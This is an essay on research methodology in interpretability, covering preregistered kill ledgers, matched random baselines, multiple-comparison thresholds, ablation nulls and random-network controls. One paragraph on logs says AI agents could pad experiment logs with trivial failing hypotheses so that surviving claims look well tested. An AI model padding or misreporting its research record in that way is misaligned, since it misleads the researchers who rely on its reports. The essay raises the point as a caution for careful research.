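Recording why a claim failed can be more useful than recording only that it did, because the reason often shows where the method can still be trusted. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a small language model would learn induction, the pattern-continuing behaviour of induction heads. A previous-token head forms before induction appears. Across 30 models that differed only in random seed, the order in which the models formed this head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the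 head gave a median warning of 975 training steps.

The paper includes an eleven-line "kill ledger". Four lines record kill criteria, conditions fixed in advance under which Howe would give up a claim. The rest mostly record failed predictions and scoring rules that proved unreliable.

One of the kill criteria concerned a different setting, networks that memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule behind them. A probe that needed no labelled data had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before this later learning. Howe then ran a preregistered confirmation test on fresh runs, and the probe raised alarms in runs that never learned the rule. The original figure was a real measurement, but the probe had largely been detecting Howe's own interventions, which sped up or delayed the learning, rather than the approach of the learning itself.

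Howe also tried to break the paper's main result. The previous-token head had worked as a warning of induction in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful only when text repeated. Howe built a second language in which the previous token always helped, then trained ten models that could not learn induction. The head formed in all ten, giving a false alarm each time. Howe then counted a warning only when the head and an early sign in the model's behaviour appeared at the same check, which gave no false alarms in the same ten runs. Anyone who wants to use the head as a warning now knows to check whether it is also useful for something else.

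The fixed 975-step warning also failed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, multiplied the gap between the head and induction by 2.27, and halving the number of examples per step multiplied it by 2.35. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that induction appeared at roughly 1.19 times the step at which the alarm triggered. Because this rule came from past runs, Howe fixed a range around the ratio and tested it on five new runs with another learning rate. All five fell inside the range. Five runs are not many, and the work covers one capability in small models, but readers can see from the ledger which parts of the rule Howe fitted to past runs and which were tested on new ones.

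### Why refutations lend credibility

Howe introduces the ledger with the sentence "Positive results are only as credible as the regime that tried to kill them." Suppose, for example, that 100 of a group's 1,000 ideas are true and that its tests pass 80 of those. If the tests also pass 5% of the 900 false ideas, 45 false ideas survive and 64% of the survivors are true. If the tests pass half of the false ideas, 450 survive and only 15% of the survivors are true. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a paper that lists only the survivors, but a log in which many ideas fail suggests that the tests are strict.

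The evidence is indirect, since a group could fill its log with ideas that nobody believed. It is stronger when the failures include ideas the group itself favoured. Chen and colleagues keep a public scorecard of 26 claims that they registered in advance, with 18 supported, 5 failed, 2 untested and 1 mixed. One of the refuted ideas was their explanation for their main positive finding. They had trained models on mathematical problems in which half of the answers were numerals and half were spelled out. Models that saw one half and then the other mostly adopted the style they saw last, but models that saw the two halves shuffled together did not. Chen and colleagues suspected that this difference came from mixing both styles within a batch, the small group of examples used in each training step. To test this, they trained models on batches that each contained only one style, presented in random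 order. If mixed batches had been the cause, these models should have behaved like the ones that saw the halves in turn. They behaved like the shuffled ones, so the explanation was wrong, though the finding itself still stood.

Chen and colleagues expected that training on two skills at once would start to hurt when a model had little spare capacity to learn, and their data showed this. But the runs they compared also differed in how many examples each model saw. When they equalised the number of examples, the effect vanished for one pair of skills and was weak for the other. They kept the claim on the scorecard and graded it mixed.

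After their best order effect disappeared on repetition, the researchers put their main finding through the same procedure. They rebuilt the training data twice and ran 48 more trainings, with a written commitment to demote the finding in the abstract if either repeat came out near zero or reversed. The original effect was −0.099, and the repeats gave −0.126 and −0.083. Readers can reasonably give this result more weight than one measured only once, though the researchers constructed all of the conflicts in the training data.

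Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, similarly cites a predictions ledger, which records hypotheses and their outcomes, with pass marks fixed before the results existed. The paper studies a small network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly while computing an answer, and uses "commit" for the repetition at which the right answer first ranks highest in the network's output.

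One early headline claim was that the activations slowed down at the commit, as though the computation had settled, and sped up afterwards. In the raw measurements, the activations moved about twice as far per step after the commit as before it. Lam-Muir had registered a set of controls to separate real movement from changes in the overall size of the activations. Movement after the commit was only 0.40 times the earlier movement when the measurement accounted for size, and 0.06 times when it counted only changes of direction. The activations shrink to their minimum size at the commit and then grow, and the apparent slowdown reflected this change in size. Lam-Muir withdrew the claim before submitting the paper, so it is a refuted claim and not a retraction.

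Another prediction narrowly failed. Lam-Muir expected the network's activations, as seen from its output layer, to change direction abruptly at the commit, and set a pass mark of 1.5 for the size of the change relative to earlier steps. The result was 1.46, so the paper reports the claim as unconfirmed. Without the pass mark, most people would have accepted 1.46 as a success.

The paper also mentions an artefact that "manufactured a coherent wrong law". It attributes this to an instrument convention, meaning a choice in how the measurement was set up, and says that "reuse-verification" caught it. It does not explain the convention or the false law, and refers readers to incident records in its repository. That is a pity, because the episode could teach other researchers more than most of the successes. Because people expect a faulty measurement to produce noise, one that produces a neat regularity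 is much harder to notice, and revealing it usually takes a separate check on the instrument.

### Objections to keeping logs

Adkins and Trapaidze put their registry in an appendix because, they write, a list of refuted hypotheses is "not itself a scientific contribution" but a record that makes the work transparent and shows how many hypotheses they tried. Kendiukhov, by contrast, suggests that documenting what doesn't work may be the most important part of the project.

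The contents of the two logs explain much of the difference. Of the 15 entries in the Recall Trap registry, four are supported, four are ideas that weren't new, two were too weakly tested to settle, and only two are labeled "refuted". The other three were confounded, superseded or short of their pass mark. Adkins and Trapaidze deliberately avoid treating all of these as the same kind of failure. One inconclusive entry showed a gain of 8.7 percentage points on 92 tasks, which shrank to 1.6 points on 499. Such a list is useful bookkeeping, but few people would read it for its own sake. Nineteen failed ways of matching genes between two networks come closer to a finding, because together they provide evidence about the networks. A refutation probably deserves its own publication when the test was strong and other people had reason to believe the claim, while the rest can stay in the record.

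Logs also take time that a small group may prefer to spend on experiments, but writing a line about a test someone has just run takes only a few minutes. The controls that make the verdict worth recording take much longer, as with the 48 extra trainings above, but a careful group would need those even without a log. Detailed records can also save time. Adkins and Trapaidze once measured a difference of +18.2 points in a setting where the model could open any file. When they checked which model had produced each transcript, they found that a default setting in a launch script had given the two sides of the comparison different models. With the same model on both sides, the difference was −1.4 points and not significant. They could find the mistake only because the transcripts showed which model had written them.

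A more serious worry is that the people who keep a log can also edit it. They can leave out embarrassing entries, write entries after the fact, or count them in a flattering way. The 2025 post on failed projects included only those its writer thought were still informative. A commenter remarked that these were hardly failures, since each had a write-up and code, and wanted to hear about projects abandoned earlier and the mistakes behind them. Beginners tend to repeat such mistakes, and experienced researchers may no longer notice them.

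The formal logs have similar weaknesses. Chen and colleagues report 18 supported and 5 failed claims on their scorecard, but elsewhere in the paper they mention 16 supported claims and 6 dead predictions. Readers would have to check the itemised scorecard in the project's repository to resolve the discrepancy. Howe registered predictions in a public repository that Howe controls, not with a third party. Adkins and Trapaidze reviewed their own registrations and separated the documents they had committed before collecting data from notes that only carried an earlier date. They also withdrew a reference to a preregistration that turned out not to exist.

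None of this suggests dishonesty, and readers can see such inconsistencies only because the groups published so much. Still, a long log is weaker evidence than it appears, because the group decides what counts as one claim and which ideas are serious enough to record. Timestamps from outside the group would rule out backdating but would not reveal experiments that nobody recorded. A curated log is better than none if readers treat it as the group's own account, but it does harm if they mistake it for an audit.

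AI agents make the problem worse because they can produce long logs with little effort. When a person had to run every experiment, a list of 141 hypotheses was some evidence of effort. Kendiukhov's list came from a loop in which a language model proposed the ideas, wrote the code and issued the verdicts. Lam-Muir credits one AI model with a share in the analysis design, reviewing and drafting, and another with building and running the experiments. An agent could fill a log with trivial variations that were bound to fail, which would make the surviving hypotheses look well tested. One agent recorded a wrong verdict on the name-picking circuit, and an agent could make that kind of error a hundred times without anyone reading the entries.

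The best argument for logging experiments is also that they are now so easy to run. An agent can run all 576 versions of the politeness analysis overnight, and a group that reports only the best of those misleads its readers far more than a group that reports the best of three tried by hand. Software can record every run automatically, including those a researcher would forget, so the count of attempts may become more reliable even as the individual verdicts become less so. Readers of such a log would do well to trust the count more than the conclusions, and to ask whether a person has re-run a few of the entries, including negative ones.

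## What must a random baseline share with the measurement it is compared to?

A random baseline should differ from the claim's own measurement only in lacking the thing claimed. A matched baseline uses the same activations, code, metric and amount of searching as the claim. Many researchers instead look up a textbook formula, copy a number from another paper, or compute random scores with a different code library. Any of these shortcuts can make the baseline so low that noise beats it. Even careful random baselines differ a good deal in strictness, as the log of 141 hypotheses showed.

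### Where the textbook formula goes wrong

Suppose the group studies a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation and has found two directions in the same layer, one for politeness and one for refusal. To see whether they are related, it computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine is 0.2.

The textbook baseline comes from random vectors whose d numbers are independent and vary equally. Take one such vector and draw d perpendicular axes, the first of them along that vector. The squared cosines between any second vector and the d axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. A random second vector favours no axis, so its squared cosine with each is 1/d on average. The cosine itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions this gives

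1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

By this standard 0.2 is nearly 13 standard deviations from zero, which practically never happens by chance.

Researchers still use a random baseline that ignores how unevenly activations vary. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares the directions that steer a model's text with those that steer its images, and counts a cosine as above baseline if it exceeds 2/√d, roughly 0.03 to 0.04 in its three models. The paper reports the unevenness separately but doesn't use it to set the threshold. It also checks whether the cosines correlate with successful steering, so the threshold isn't its only evidence.

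The numbers in a real activation are neither independent nor equally variable. Statisticians summarise how they vary, separately and together, in a covariance matrix, written Σ. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, which usually differ enormously. Let x and y be two independent random vectors with mean zero and this covariance. Along direction i, the product of their two components averages zero and has variance λᵢ × λᵢ. The products for different directions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the average of (x·y)² is the sum of the λᵢ², or tr(Σ²). The average squared length of each vector is the sum of the λᵢ, or tr(Σ). The squared cosine is (x·y)² divided by both squared lengths, so its typical value is

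tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1/PR, where PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the participation ratio (PR) as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum. Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 have a PR of 9/3 = 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance. PR cannot exceed d, and when it equals d the formula reduces to the textbook one.

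If the participation ratio in the group's layer is 15, the typical cosine between two unrelated vectors is 1/√15, or about 0.26, so the group's cosine of 0.2 is less than one standard deviation from zero. If 15 dimensions shared the variance equally, about 45% of random pairs would have a cosine at least that far from zero. The group's finding, which seemed nearly certain before, is now consistent with chance, even though the two directions are the same.

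The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio. It is exact when the variance is equal across a few dimensions. A participation ratio of 15 could also come from a single direction holding 26% of the variance, with the rest spread evenly over the other 4,095. The typical cosine would then be about 0.20. A cosine of 0.2 is ordinary in either case, but a group with a borderline result should draw several thousand random pairs from its own activations and count how many have a cosine at least as large as the one it measured.

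Treating the politeness direction as a random draw from the activations makes sense if it was found by a common method, subtracting the average activation on rude messages from the average on polite ones. If the labels meant nothing, this difference would be noise with covariance proportional to Σ, because averaging shrinks noise without changing its shape. Directions from a trained probe would have a different distribution, because training can give extra weight to dimensions that barely vary. For a probe, the group should shuffle the labels, train again and use the resulting directions as the baseline.

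### Why another paper's number won't do

The derivation also assumed that the average activation is zero. Raw activations usually share a large common offset, which makes them point in similar directions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in the most affected layers of older models such as GPT-2, one to three of the 768 dimensions accounted for most of the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens.

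The size of the offset depends on the model. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that the average cosine between activations for unrelated questions exceeds 0.90 in several Qwen models. In such a model, a cosine of 0.85 between a question and its translation, though high, would be lower than the average for unrelated questions and so would not be evidence of shared meaning. The researchers therefore subtract a baseline measured separately for each model and layer. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) had already proposed subtracting the average cosine between random words from the same layer.

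Removing the offset doesn't make models comparable, because the participation ratio varies too. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured this ratio in six models on the same 100,000 tokens. At the final layer, variance was concentrated in few directions in the GPT-2 models but spread out in the Pythia and Qwen models, although in the Qwen models it was concentrated at the middle layer. A threshold set at Pythia's final layer would therefore be too low for GPT-2's.

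The participation ratio also depends on how much text is used to compute it. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) notes that researchers usually compute it from the covariance of a sample. Once the average is subtracted, 100 sampled activations vary in at most 99 directions, so their participation ratio can't exceed 99, whatever the true value. A group that copies a participation ratio from a paper with a different sample size may be copying a property of that paper's sample.

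More elaborate measures need their own baselines. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measured how far two weight matrices act on the same directions. For the plain version of the measure, 1,000 simulated pairs of random matrices had an average overlap of 0.1427, which matched the paper's formula. Another version gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. No formula exists for this version, so the paper passed random matrices through the same weighting. The baseline needs that weighting because even unrelated matrices can overlap more when the data vary in few directions.

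### The best of 24,576

So far the group has compared one pair of directions. Suppose it now trains a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 24,576 features, scores each feature by how differently it responds to polite and rude messages, and reports the highest scorer. If no feature had anything to do with politeness, a test at the 5% level would still pass

24,576 × 0.05 ≈ 1,230

of them. The winner will look impressive by chance, as with the equally good training recipes, so the fair comparison is with the best of 24,576 random candidates.

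If random scores follow a bell curve, the chance that one exceeds the average by more than t standard deviations falls off roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among N candidates, about N × e^(−t²/2) will exceed t by luck. This number drops to one when t² = 2 ln N, so the best random score should be near √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. For N = 24,576, ln N is 10.1, which gives about 4.5 standard deviations. The approximation is a little higher than the true average of the best score, but it grows with N in the right way.

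| Candidates searched | √(2 ln N) | Average best random score | Threshold that the best random score beats 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 24,576 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

A feature that scores 3.5 standard deviations would be a remarkable result if the group had chosen it in advance. But if it is the top scorer among 24,576 features, its score is lower than the top score would be, on average, in pure noise. The threshold rises slowly as the search widens, so reporting the full search does little to weaken a strong result. Searching the same dictionary size in all 32 layers of a model multiplies the candidates by 32 but raises the threshold only from 4.6 to about 5.3.

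The two mistakes are much worse together. Suppose the group searches the dictionary for the feature whose direction has the highest cosine with its politeness direction. If all 4,096 dimensions varied independently and equally, a single random candidate would exceed 0.026 one time in twenty, and the best of 24,576 would exceed 0.072 one time in twenty. If 15 dimensions shared the variance equally, those thresholds would be 0.43 and 0.89. A winning cosine of 0.6 is therefore eight times the best-of-24,576 threshold in the first case but well below it in the second. The bell curve can't be used to calculate that threshold with so few effective dimensions, because 4.6 standard deviations of 0.26 each come to about 1.2, and a cosine can't exceed 1.

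These figures assume independent candidates, but many dictionary features resemble each other, so the calculated threshold is somewhat too strict. The group can instead estimate the threshold by shuffling the polite and rude labels, scoring all 24,576 features again, recording the highest score, and repeating this a few hundred times. Alternatively, it can pick the best feature using half of its messages and test only that feature on the other half, which removes the need to correct for the search.

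Choosing a layer is also a form of search. Jiang's *Refit the Probe* describes small models in which a probe reads the target perfectly at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depends on how the code breaks ties. For one model, different runs selected two different layers. Removing the probe's direction reduced the model's performance by 12 to 14% at one layer and had no effect at the other.

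### The size of an intervention

If an experiment changes activations, its baseline must change them by a comparable amount. A puzzle about sparse autoencoders shows how much the kind of random change matters. When researchers replaced GPT-2 small's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model's predictions changed far more than when they moved the activations the same distance in a random direction. Some researchers called the reconstruction errors pathological.

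The random directions in that comparison gave every dimension equal weight, unlike real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, instead used the difference between two artificial activations drawn with the covariance of real ones. At layer 6, the reconstruction errors then changed the predictions about as much as the baseline did, although how closely the two matched varied considerably between layers. They also found that an earlier attempt to fix the problem had made the baseline too harsh instead of too mild. It had moved each activation towards another random one, which partly subtracts the original activation and so does more damage than adding something unrelated.

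Similar choices arise for steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change what it does. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering direction with three kinds of random direction. The first gives every dimension equal weight. The second lies within the eight directions in which the activations vary most. The third takes the pairs of texts that produced the steering direction, randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference, and averages the results. This keeps the data, method and scale the same and should destroy the link with the label, but the result can still point partly along the real direction because the flips seldom cancel exactly. With 16 pairs, one sign typically outnumbers the other by a quarter of the total, so about a quarter of the real effect remains in the "random" direction.

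A baseline for a purely geometric claim should also match the size of what was measured. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between the six leading directions of models from different families. Shuffling the words gave a null of 0.025, so nearly all of the overlap seemed to come from structure the models share. A second null, which kept the length of each word's displacement and randomised only its direction, gave 0.636. That leaves 0.063 to explain, about 9% of the original overlap. The remainder is clearly above zero, but it supports a much weaker claim.

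Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, asked how much of an ablation's damage any change of the same size would cause. They studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence through a running memory. Mean ablation replaces a block's output with its average over a set of reference images, which is equivalent to adding the difference between the average and the actual output to the network's activations. As a baseline, they added the same difference with its values shuffled among the channels, keeping each shuffle fixed across images. The shuffled change has the same length and is added at the same place, but it is no longer related to what the block computed. They ran ten shuffles per block on 50,000 images.

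The content effect is how much more accuracy the real ablation removes than the shuffled one. The table also gives the content share, which is roughly the size of the content effects relative to the damage. DeiT-Small and Swin-T are image classifiers without Mamba blocks.

| Model | Average damage per block (percentage points) | Average content effect | Largest effect in either direction | Content share |
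|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

When Kousar and Zia ablated the block that seemed most important in MambaVision-T, performance fell by 1.13 points, compared with 1.29 for the shuffled version. This mostly shows that the network is fragile at that point, although an ordinary ablation study would have led readers to conclude that the block computes something the network particularly needs. The 90% interval for the average content effect, from −0.044 to +0.016, lay well within the margin of 0.10 points that Kousar and Zia chose after a pilot run.

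The controls make the result more believable, since they show that the method can detect content effects. They also complicate it, because MambaVision-T's content effects are about as large as Swin-T's as a share of the damage. The most distinctive thing about MambaVision-T is therefore how little damage any single block does. Shuffling can also be an unfair baseline. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation only 1.4, probably because shuffling moved large values into channels that normally hold small ones. The content share counts effects in either direction, so this layer inflates DeiT-Small's share of 0.91. Kousar and Zia also tested MambaVision-T with a second null, which flips signs at random but keeps each channel's magnitude in place, and got almost the same average as with shuffling.

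A single shuffle can also mislead. For Swin-T's first block, one shuffle gave an estimated content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten was 0.32. The image size used to compute the averages matters too. When Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision-T on larger images, the content effect was +0.23 points with averages recomputed at that size and −0.005 with averages from the smaller images.

Blocks that seem dispensable one at a time may still matter together. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T caused a 20.6-point drop, nearly seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks caused a 7.8-point drop, even when each stage of the network used one shared shuffle to keep the changes aligned. The single-block baseline was appropriate for claims about single blocks, but it couldn't support the conclusion that the blocks' content doesn't matter.

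### Reading and editing the same activation

A baseline can use the right model, data and size of change but still be computed from the wrong activations. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this problem when comparing transformers with Mamba language models. The activations that pass from block to block are called the residual stream, and each block adds its output to them. A Mamba block returns its output and the earlier stream separately, so a researcher who saves only the stream gets activations from one block too early. Jiang measured the difference between the saved and the true activations, relative to the length of the true ones, at 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. The standard code for some transformers can cause a similar error, because the last activation it returns has already gone through a final normalisation step.

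Suppose the group trains its politeness probe on one of these versions and ablates the direction in the other. The direction may mean little there, so removing it could have no more effect than removing a random one. The group would then record a refutation caused by a coding error. A covariance matrix estimated from the wrong version would also give the wrong participation ratio and cosine threshold.

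Normalisation causes a further mismatch. Researchers often rescale each dimension to the same variance before training a probe, then convert the probe's direction back to the original scale by dividing by each dimension's standard deviation. This can produce a direction along which the activations barely vary. In a Mamba model that Jiang trained to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random direction. Removing it lowered performance by 0.02%, but this doesn't show whether the model used the information. Jiang's controls include the 200 random directions, out of 10,000, whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Removing these lowered performance by at most 0.4%.

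Jiang's main result is that ablating a probe's direction usually doesn't remove the information the probe read. In every case, a new probe trained on the ablated activations recovered the original accuracy, for example 0.988 after ablation against 0.987 before. The information survives because it is redundant. If a model stores the same fact in two places and the probe reads the first, removing that copy leaves the second intact. A large drop in performance then shows only that the model relied on the first copy, and the absence of a drop doesn't show that the model can do without the fact.

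Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to test whether a model needs the information. The method trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance or a fixed budget runs out. Removing all these directions from the running model is a much stronger test, but it also deletes a large part of the activation. The baseline must therefore remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

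In small four-layer models, on the odd-or-even task and a task about combining permutations, removing one direction reduced above-chance performance by 0 to 4.9%. Removing the full subspace reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces of equal size reduced it by at most 3.9%. An appendix gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two models on the odd-or-even task, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.9% in the main text. Even those drops are far smaller than most of those from removing the full subspace.

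Matching the number of dimensions matters on a third task, counting how deeply brackets nest. The method used its full budget of 100 directions in activations with only 128 dimensions. Deleting random subspaces of that size reduced performance by 31 to 64%, so almost any deletion that large would have looked like evidence that the model needed the information. At 32 directions, the comparison was informative again for the transformer, where deleting the method's directions reduced performance by 83% and deleting random ones reduced it by 4%.

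Jiang's experiments use toy tasks and small models, the results vary widely between training runs, and in the larger pretrained models the procedure reached chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can decode. But the check requires just one extra probe, and any group can run it.

### When the library changes the numbers

Interpretability researchers often load models with TransformerLens, an open-source library that gives access to a model's activations. For years its default loader also rewrote the weights to make them easier to interpret. The library's reference page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, documents these changes, which leave the model's predicted probabilities the same, apart from rounding, but alter the numbers that researchers measure.

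Centring takes each vector a model writes into its activations and subtracts the average of the vector's numbers from each of them. If the model's normalisation already subtracts that average before each layer reads the activations, centring doesn't affect the model's output, but it can change the cosine between two activations. For example, the invented activations (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) have a cosine of 10/14, or about 0.71. Subtracting the average of 2 from each number gives (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), whose cosine is −1. A baseline from centred activations therefore can't be used to judge a claim measured on raw ones.

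The loader also folds each normalisation step's scaling factors into the weights of the next layer, which changes the result of comparing those weights with a direction. It centres the final layer that produces the logits, which shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount. This changes raw logits but not the difference between two of them. By default, the library also adds a marker to the start of each text. Attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, so average attention scores with and without the marker aren't comparable.

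The defaults have since changed. In April, Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new recommended loader keeps the raw weights from Hugging Face, the main public source of open models. TransformerLens' migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. Users must now turn on the old processing themselves, and according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, they can't undo it without reloading the model. The older loader still works, with its old defaults. Two groups using the same library and model can therefore get different activations, as can a single group that updates the library halfway through a project.

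The problem does not affect some measurements. The overlap of 0.063 between model families was the same with raw and centred output weights, because the researchers built the measure from covariances, which do not change when a common offset is added. It is unknown how often the problem has produced a false finding, but papers can record the library version and loading options in one line.

### Building a matched baseline

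The order of the steps matters because researchers who have already seen their result will find reasons to prefer the baseline that makes it look stronger. For the politeness direction, the steps could be as follows.

1. Write down exactly what the measurement uses: the model, the library version and loading options, the layer and token position, any normalisation, the messages and the metric. Check that the code reads and edits the same activation.
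2. Count every candidate the group will search, including layers and alternative metrics.
3. Decide what "absent" means for this claim. For a probe it usually means shuffled labels. For an ablation it means a change that carries none of the component's information.
4. Introduce the randomness as early as possible, so that everything after it stays the same. Shuffling the labels and training the probe again is better than drawing a random direction at the end.
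5. Match the size of the intervention, which may mean its length, its variance or the number of dimensions removed. Some cases need more than one of these.
6. Run the random version through the same code and the same search, and keep its best score.
7. Repeat this often enough to see the spread. If none of N random runs matches the real score, the smallest p-value the group can claim is 1/(N + 1), so 19 runs only just reach 5% and 500 reach about 0.2%.
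8. Add a second baseline that preserves something the first one destroys, such as the covariance of the activations, and report both. If they disagree, the claim holds only against the weaker one. A baseline can also fail by being impossible to beat, as *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found for covariance-matched directions in some models, so the group should run it on a case where the effect is known to exist.

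## What did random networks and random features show when used as baselines?

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotions. A dead fish can't judge emotions, so the analysis had to be wrong. It had tested activity at a very large number of points without correcting for the number of tests.

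Interpretability researchers can test a method on a network that has learned nothing by giving the network random weights. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. Later experiments applied the same test to probes and sparse autoencoders, or randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network.

### Sentiment in a random BERT

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated at the 5% level with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training set.

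The correlations are similar to the salmon result, since about one unrelated component in twenty would pass that threshold by chance. The probe succeeds for a different reason. A random BERT still starts from one fixed vector for each word, so the average over a sentence depends on which words are in it, and a probe can learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative. The activations do contain sentiment information, but it came from the text, so the probe's success doesn't show that BERT learned to recognise sentiment.

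To guard against this mistake, Méloux and colleagues compare the trained network with 20 random copies of it. A trained layer must beat all 20 to count as significant, because that gives a p-value of 1/21, or 4.8%, while losing to just one gives 2/21, or 9.5%.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the copies with random weights. At every layer, at least one random copy did as well as the trained network. When the probes had to identify parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers significantly beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a simple guess. In a third experiment, probes read the location of places from a small language model. Its random copies kept the trained word vectors and had random weights everywhere else. The trained model's last layers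 still clearly beat these copies, so those layers must add something to what the word vectors already contain.

The sentiment result is inconclusive and doesn't refute the claim that BERT learns sentiment. The trained network's lead over the random ones grew in the later layers, and 20 random copies are too few for a strong test. Correcting for testing twelve layers would require a p-value below 0.42%, which takes at least 239 random copies.

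### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar" and think there is a deeper problem. In the dead salmon study, the apparent brain activity disappeared once neuroscientists corrected for multiple tests. In interpretability, they argue, several incompatible explanations often fit the same network equally well, so no correction can pick the true one. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

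Their proposal is to treat an explanation as something a researcher estimates from data, like the effect of a drug. The researcher first fixes the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over the questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts).

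If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. Otherwise the researcher should report all the explanations that tie for the lowest error, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

A hypothetical network shows how the choice of questions matters. It has two attention heads, A and B, and either one alone is enough to keep its replies polite. The table shows whether each of three explanations correctly predicts the outcome of an experiment.

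| Explanation | Keep only the heads it names | Remove A | Remove B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does it | Right | Wrong | Right | 1/3 |
| B does it | Right | Right | Wrong | 1/3 |
| Either is enough | Right | Right | Right | 0 |

A group that runs only the experiment in the second column can't tell which explanation is right, and it will probably publish whichever one it thought of first. Running the two removals as well shows which is right. The usual faithfulness score for a circuit amounts to running only the second-column experiment, although real networks often have backup components like these.

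The proposal is sensible, but Méloux and colleagues describe it as tentative, and their experiments only test probes against random networks. Researchers would still choose the questions, and could pick ones that suit an explanation they favour. Non-identifiability also doesn't explain everything the paper lists. Whether a probe can read sentiment from a random BERT has a definite answer (yes), and the error comes from treating that as the answer to a different question.

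### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Researchers can make the same mistake on a larger scale with sparse autoencoders, because a dictionary has far too many features to check by hand. They therefore use language models to check the features, an approach called automatic interpretability scoring. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description of it. It then sees other texts with certain tokens marked, and judges from the description whether the marks show where the feature is active. The score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

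In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) asked whether automated interpretability scores are lower when the network has learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on five versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
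| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights become random numbers | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except those that turn words into vectors and back | The trained word vectors |
| Step 0 | The weights go back to their values before training | The architecture |
| Control | Every word gets a new random vector each time it occurs | All the trained weights |

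For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Other common measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations, were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. The re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did, probably because their weights were the right size.

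The control is the most informative row because it shows that a low score is possible. It has trained weights but no stable vector for any word. The randomised networks have no learned weights, except for the word vectors in one version, but the same word always starts from the same vector. The high scores therefore apparently came from a stable link between words and activations, which any network has before training.

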